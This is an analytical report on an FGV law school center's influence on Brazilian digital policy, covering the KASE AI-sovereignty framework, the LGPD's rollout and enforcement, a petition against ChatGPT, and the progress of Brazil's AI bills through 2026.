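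Belli and Bhinder suggest measures for each layer under five headings: governance, regulation, industrial policy, training and international cooperation. Their table has 60 entries, which they describe as examples to choose from. They disclose using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help work out the entries, and take responsibility for the content. They advise governments to strengthen their institutions before adding complicated rules, and want the DCO to coordinate joint purchasing and investment. The report is advice and not yet policy, since the DCO says it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the organization or its members.

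They also admit that legal interoperability has a drawback, because compatible rules tend to become similar. They therefore propose that countries agree on formats, procedures and recognition of each other's tests, while each decides for itself what to permit. This usefully corrects Belli's earlier proposals on data transfers, but such agreements are hard to separate from decisions about what to permit. A country that accepts another's safety test, for example, also accepts much of its judgement about what is safe.

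Hardware is a bigger problem. By the report's own figures, Nvidia has over 80% of the AI chip market. If ten countries shared a data centre, they would split the cost, but they would probably still buy chips from Nvidia, and the host would gain power over the other nine. Buying together might lower the price, but it wouldn't exempt them from an American export ban.

Belli accepts that the hard part is making cooperation last between unequal states with different interests. The DCO report cites EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, as a precedent. But EU members already had a common budget and common courts, which the DCO's members lack.

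### Is full sovereignty an illusion?

Some scholars call total AI sovereignty an illusion. As Belli summarises them, they say the idea overlooks the physical infrastructure behind AI or mistakes control over objects for real capability. They would aim instead for resilience, the ability to withstand external shocks.

He concedes most of this. In 2023 he called the full set of layers an ideal that all countries should strive for, though some might never reach it. In 2026 he wrote that self-sufficiency is "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and can't be the objective. The objection therefore applies to governments that promise complete independence, but not to Belli's current position.

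Belli is right to require agency as well as resilience. Agency includes a say over how AI systems work and which standards they follow. A country could lack that say even if it had enough spare suppliers and chips to survive a crisis.

Tanner and colleagues reach nearly the same position, which they call "managed interdependence". They think almost no country can feasibly control every layer, because a few firms and states dominate important parts of the supply chain. They recommend that countries use several suppliers, adopt common standards and form alliances. They also discuss a "third AI stack" that middle-sized countries would build together, with Brazil contributing renewable energy. This idea is very close to cooperative digital sovereignty.

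The two differ more in what they fear. Belli worries most about digital colonisation, and wants governments to mandate interoperability and finance alternatives. Tanner and colleagues share his concern about concentrated power, but give more space to protectionism, wasted public money and incompatible national systems. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among Brookings's donors. Tanner and colleagues say that donations didn't influence the findings, and their warning about waste is reasonable regardless, because a national data centre without enough users would be an expensive mistake.

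Their method is also better for setting priorities. For each layer they ask whether a disruption would hold up everything else, whether policy can improve matters within about three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether the country can reduce the risk of a dependence it can't avoid. A Brazilian official could use these questions to choose between chips and applications. Under KASE both matter, and the build-or-cooperate procedure doesn't settle which to do first.

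### Does KASE measure anything?

KASE has no weights, thresholds or scores. Belli and Bhinder call their method qualitative and propose benchmarks only as a next step. The framework therefore provides no way to settle a disagreement about, for example, Brazil in 2023. One careful analyst might call the country partly sovereign, citing its electricity, data protection law and chip company, while another might call it dependent because it lacked advanced processors and foreign platforms held the data.

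Singh and Sengupta, two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, show what a numerical version would require. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and alignment with national norms (N). The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Each score rises with spending, but with diminishing returns. The data score is D = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how well the country turns money into capacity. The score for models also includes a bonus, θDC, where C is the computing score and θ is how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. The bonus is zero if the country has no data or no computing.

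A formula doesn't end the disagreement, because somebody still has to choose the weights. Suppose a country scores 0.6 on data, 0.2 on computing, 0.3 on models and 0.7 on norms. An analyst who gives data and norms 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each, gets a total of 0.57. One who reverses the weights gets 0.33. With the formula, the two analysts can see exactly what they disagree about, which they can't do with KASE.

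A weighted sum may also be the wrong rule for Belli's theory, because it lets plentiful hydropower make up for missing chips. Belli insists that the layers depend on each other, which suggests that the weakest layer should limit the total, but he never says how to combine them.

Tanner and colleagues do rank countries, by giving points to the top five in each of several datasets. Brazil isn't in the top five for any layer. But a country that came sixth in every dataset would get no points, so the ranking is a poor guide to countries in the middle, and they don't consider it definitive. Their judgement of the UAE also shows how hard agency is to assess. They write that the Microsoft deal cedes control to an American company, and later that joint data centre agreements between the UAE and the US give local players agency.

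Belli and Bhinder want DCO members to test the framework by assessing themselves. A government that has already advertised a project as sovereign would then judge its own claim. Outside assessors with published criteria would be more likely to catch sovereignty-washing.

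## What part has the center played in Brazil's data protection law and AI bill?

The center's researchers have mostly been critics and advisers on Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and its AI bill. They have published analyses and answered a government consultation, and Belli took a complaint about ChatGPT to the data protection authority (ANPD). The center helped draft the Marco Civil, but it has no known role in drafting the LGPD or the AI bill.

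### What the LGPD requires

The LGPD applies to organisations that process personal data in Brazil, and to foreign ones that process data to offer goods or services there, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Brazil*. An organisation needs a legal basis to use the data, such as consent or a contract. It must collect no more than it needs, explain clearly what it does with the data, and not use it to discriminate unlawfully. People can ask to see and correct the data it holds about them.

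Article 20 is the most important provision for AI. If a computer alone makes a decision that affects somebody's interests, such as refusing a loan, that person can ask for a review and for clear information about the criteria. A human doesn't have to carry out the review, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019.

The ANPD writes the detailed rules, handles complaints and punishes violations. It can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. It issued its first sanction in July 2023, against a very small company accused of offering a contact list of voters in the town of Ubatuba, according to Baker McKenzie's *First sanction for non-compliance with the General Data Protection Law* (2023).

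### The confusion of 2020

In July 2020, Belli and Zingales described the law's difficult start as it was happening, in *Brazilian Data Protection under Covid-19*. Brazil had adopted the LGPD in August 2018, and its starting date was later set for August 2020. During the pandemic, the president issued an executive order that moved the date to May 2021. If Congress didn't confirm the order within 120 days, it would lapse and the date would return to August 2020. Companies therefore couldn't know whether they had one month or ten left to prepare.

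Belli and Zingales were more worried that the ANPD didn't exist yet. The LGPD left the authority to decide matters such as when data counts as anonymous and how to report a breach, so even a company that wanted to comply couldn't be sure how.

In April 2020, another executive order required telecoms operators to give the national statistics agency the names, phone numbers and addresses of more than 200 million subscribers. The Supreme Court annulled it in May and recognised a fundamental right to data protection. Belli and Zingales see the ruling as one good result of the confusion. They argue that the judges were bolder because Brazil had neither a data protection law in force nor an authority to apply one.

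Their warning about the date was sound. Congress didn't accept the delay to 2021, and the LGPD took effect on 18 September 2020. The ANPD still wasn't operating and couldn't impose sanctions until August 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *Brazil’s LGPD comes into force without national data protection authority*. Until then, enforcement depended on private lawsuits and public prosecutors. The essay records the problem well, but nothing indicates that it affected what Congress or the president did.

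### Compliance research and a conference

The center has since studied how companies apply the law. According to CTS-FGV, one project uses court decisions to build risk indicators for online shops. The researchers also want to use the results to propose private insurance for data protection risks. An insurer could charge careless shops more, giving them a reason to improve even if the ANPD never inspected them.

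The data and AI regulation group examines generative AI services. *IA Generativa e LGPD* (Belli, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), a discussion paper from this work, covers the services' transparency and how they could comply with the data protection law. The state government of Bahia hosts a copy on its website, so someone there probably found it useful, but that doesn't show that Bahia changed a policy because of it.

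The ANPD was working on the same subject. It had published a non-binding study of generative AI in late 2024 that focused particularly on companies that collect training data from across the internet, according to IAPP's *What Brazil's ANPD expects from companies using generative AI*. In 2025 it also compiled the responses to a public call for input on AI and Article 20. The center's paper can't have prompted the ANPD's study, which came out first.

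The center's most regular contact with officials is probably CPDP LatAm, the Latin American edition of a European conference on computers, privacy and data protection. Belli directs it, and the center presents research there to regulators and policymakers. At the July 2022 conference, ANPD staff told Belli and two colleagues informally that only two or three people at the authority had a technical background. The three used that estimate in a paper questioning whether the ANPD could regulate AI.

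### The petition about ChatGPT

In May 2023, Belli published an article arguing that ChatGPT violated the LGPD, and a petition to the ANPD against its developer, OpenAI, followed. BMA Advogados' *Data Protection and Large Language Models* (2023), a Brazilian law firm's account, lists four suspected violations:

- OpenAI gave people inadequate information about its use of their data;
- it had no legal basis for processing the data;
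- it didn't respect people's rights under the LGPD;
- it hadn't appointed a data protection officer.

The first two closely resemble the objections of Italy's data protection authority, which had stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data that March. The authority relaxed its order within six weeks, after OpenAI added information, a way to object and age checks.

The ANPD did much less. On 31 July 2023, it told a journalist from the fact-checking site Aos Fatos that it had received two submissions about ChatGPT, a petition about a right that OpenAI hadn't properly respected and a complaint about a data leak. The ANPD's reply, *Reportagem sobre fiscalização chat GPT* (2023), doesn't name the petitioner, but the description fits Belli's petition. The ANPD was monitoring both submissions, a stage that comes before any formal inspection. It had one open case, about whether OpenAI should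 have reported a leak, but had opened it because of a press report.

Some news outlets had reported an investigation into the complaints, but BMA Advogados found no official mention of it on the ANPD's website by October 2023. No later decision on the petition is known.

The type of procedure may have been part of the problem. Palhares and Villela (2023) explain in *ANPD divulga página para envio de denúncias e petições de titulares* that a petition is for people who have tried and failed to exercise their rights with the company. A petition therefore suits an unanswered request for one's own data better than a general claim that a company has no legal basis for training its models. The ANPD was also new to enforcement and issued its first sanction only that July.

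Brazil's data protection authority later acted much more firmly against another AI developer, Meta. In 2024 it ordered the company to stop using personal data from social media to train AI, one of the actions described in the white paper *Brazil Amps Up Enforcement of Data Protection Law*. In May 2025, federal prosecutors recommended that OpenAI warn ChatGPT users when an answer contains information generated by the model instead of taken from a verified source, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Public Prosecutor's Office issued a formal recommendation to OpenAI* (2025). Like Belli, they relied on the LGPD, but their concern was false information about people, and no link to the petition is known.

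### The first AI bill

The center's main work on AI legislation is about an earlier bill, 21/2020, which had only ten articles. Congressman Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021.

In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) apply the Collingridge dilemma to Brazil's AI bill. The dilemma is that governments can easily shape a new technology while it is young, but don't yet know its effects; by the time they do, the technology is too widespread to change easily. Belli and his coauthors argue that Brazil was legislating early but still had both problems, because it made little use of the information it already had and proposed rules too weak to have much effect.

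Part of their evidence comes from the center's experience. In 2020, a team led by Ivar Hartmann answered the government's consultation on a national AI strategy. They proposed an independent AI regulator that could review and license automated decision systems, and decide when people need a detailed explanation or a human review. The consultation received over 900 contributions, but the strategy created no such regulator. When Belli and colleagues later asked to attend meetings of the committee overseeing the strategy, they got no reply.

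Belli and colleagues also objected to Bill 21/2020's liability rules. Outside consumer cases and public services, a victim would usually have had to prove that a developer or operator was at fault. If a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her race, she may not know that a program made the decision, let alone be able to show which company caused the error. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, the Roman lawyers' term for an impossible proof.

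Their third objection was that the bill was weaker than existing law. The LGPD prohibits using personal data for unlawful discrimination, while the bill only asked developers to "mitigate" the possibility. Article 20 of the LGPD gives people a right to information about any fully automated decision that affects their interests. The bill would have required transparency about a system's general criteria only where there was a considerable risk to fundamental rights, so a company could have cited it as a reason to explain less.

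### Bill 2338/2023

In February 2022, the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to write a better bill instead of passing the Chamber's. Belli and colleagues praised the commission's effort to consult a varied group of people, but noted the criticism that all its members were lawyers and none was Black. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

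Like the EU's AI Act, the bill sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses. It bans systems of "excessive risk", such as those that exploit people's vulnerabilities to make them harm themselves. It allows high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, health care and policing, but the organisations responsible must assess their effects and document how they work. The duties for other systems are lighter.

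The Senate approved an amended text of the AI bill on 10 December 2024. It would give everyone affected by an AI system rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human review. Bolsonaro removed human review from the LGPD, and the bill would restore it for high-risk systems.

Lawyers writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) expected the bill to become law that year, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). An agreement mattered because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to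 the Senate. In July, the vote was postponed again, this time until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). No vote has been confirmed since then, so the bill was probably still pending in early December 2026.

Meanwhile, in June 2026, the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers that would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

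### Did the center's proposals reach the bill?

The Senate's text is much closer to what the center's researchers wanted than Bill 21/2020 was.

| The researchers' proposal | Bill 21/2020 | Bill 2338 as introduced, 2023 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised, independent AI regulator | No new regulator | The government must designate an authority | The ANPD coordinates existing sector regulators |
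| Several liability regimes, depending on risk, autonomy and the people involved | Usually proof of fault, with exceptions for consumers and public services | Liability without fault for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others | Existing civil and consumer law; courts consider risk and autonomy and can shift the burden of proof |
| Rights at least as strong as the LGPD's | "Mitigate" discrimination; limited transparency | Rights to non-discrimination, explanation and challenge | Non-discrimination for everybody; explanation and human review for high-risk systems |

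The Senate's bill comes closest to the center's proposals on liability. Belli and colleagues wanted the rules to depend on a system's risk and autonomy, each company's role and the user's vulnerability. The bill includes all of these in some form. It also lets a judge require the company to disprove its responsibility if proof would be too hard for the victim, which would help the rejected job applicant. But Brazil's consumer code has let judges shift the burden of proof since 1990, so the senators could have got that idea without the center.

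The Senate's AI bill follows the center less closely on the choice of regulator. The center had proposed a specialised body with the power to license systems. The Senate instead chose the ANPD, whose capacity Belli and colleagues had doubted, and its bill relies mostly on organisations to assess their own systems. The ANPD had also sought the role. In its July 2023 reply about ChatGPT, it linked its work on the case to its position that it should oversee personal data in AI.

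The researchers got most of what they wanted on rights. However, the Senate's text limits the right to an explanation to high-risk systems, a milder version of the limit they criticised in 2022. The LGPD would still cover other fully automated decisions based on personal data if courts read the two laws together.

No known submission, hearing record or citation connects the center's 2022 paper to Bill 2338. Danilo Doneda, who wrote with Belli on data protection and sat on the commission of jurists, is a possible personal link. But Doneda was a main author of the LGPD, and another member, Miriam Wimmer, was a director of the ANPD. They would have wanted an AI law consistent with the LGPD whether or not they had read the center's paper. Other groups had also criticised Bill 21/2020's liability rule at public hearings, and the Chamber added the exceptions for consumers and public services in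 response. The center was most likely one of many groups asking for similar things.

### The case against a strict law

Companies worry that detailed rules would make AI slower and more expensive to develop in Brazil. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, asked for flexible regulation in its *Top Ten Recommendations for Regulating AI in Brazil* (2023). CIPL's president, Bojana Bellamy, had testified at a seminar of the jurists' commission in June 2022, and CIPL sent comments on Bill 2338 in December 2023. CIPL's access to the process is therefore better documented than the center's.

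The argument is strongest for small companies. A large platform can pay a legal department to assess a hiring program, but a start-up with five employees may abandon the product. If so, the law would help the foreign companies whose dominance worries Belli.

Belli and colleagues accept part of this. They criticised Bill 21/2020 because its general duties could burden small developers and be too weak for AI in health care or transport. They also opposed a rival Senate proposal to require human oversight of every automated decision, since many decisions carry little risk. They argue that duties should increase with risk, which is also the basis of Bill 2338.

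The Senate made several concessions to these concerns. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, the bill would exempt research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, as long as the developer respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. Companies that only store or transport data for AI systems would also be exempt. Senators dropped the liability without fault that the jurists had proposed for high-risk systems, and took social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

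These changes protect laboratories and platforms more than the start-up with the hiring program, which would still have to meet the high-risk duties once it began selling the program. Delay also hurts companies. Startupi reports that, with no general AI law in place, they had to adapt quickly to the electoral court's strict AI rules for the 2026 elections without knowing what the general law would require.

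Belli argues in his work on AI sovereignty that a good law would also depend on the regulator's capacity. When he and colleagues assessed the ANPD in 2022, it had just grown from 36 to 72 staff, most of them on loan from other agencies. Its responsibilities have increased since. Two decrees of May 2026 require online platforms, under the Marco Civil, to take care to prevent certain harms, and the ANPD's draft agenda for 2027 and 2028 includes defining how far the platforms' duties extend. If the AI bill passes, the ANPD will also have to coordinate AI regulation.

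### Seats on government bodies

Belli can also advise the federal government through two formal positions. He is a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, and in July 2025 he joined the advisory council of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation, according to Tech Policy Press.

Neither position lets Belli make law. The government created the cybersecurity committee by decree in December 2023 to monitor the national cybersecurity policy and propose improvements. Most of its members represent public bodies. Belli can argue there for the general cybersecurity law and national agency that the center has proposed, but Congress would have to pass the law. The digital transformation council advises a committee of ministries, which can ignore its advice. There is no known public record of what Belli has proposed in either body or whether the government accepted it.

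### Anatel and Goiás

According to FGV, Anatel cited a law school study when promoting a new model of internet access. That would be a more direct case of official use, but neither the study nor its author is known. It may be Belli's research on community networks, which residents build and run themselves in places that commercial operators neglect. He has promoted these networks for years as a new way to connect people. Even if the study is his, a citation made while promoting the model doesn't show that the study led Anatel to choose it.

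Ronaldo Lemos led the work on the AI law that the state of Goiás adopted in 2025. He did so through ITS Rio, more than a decade after he had left FGV, though his role can make the law easy to associate with the center.
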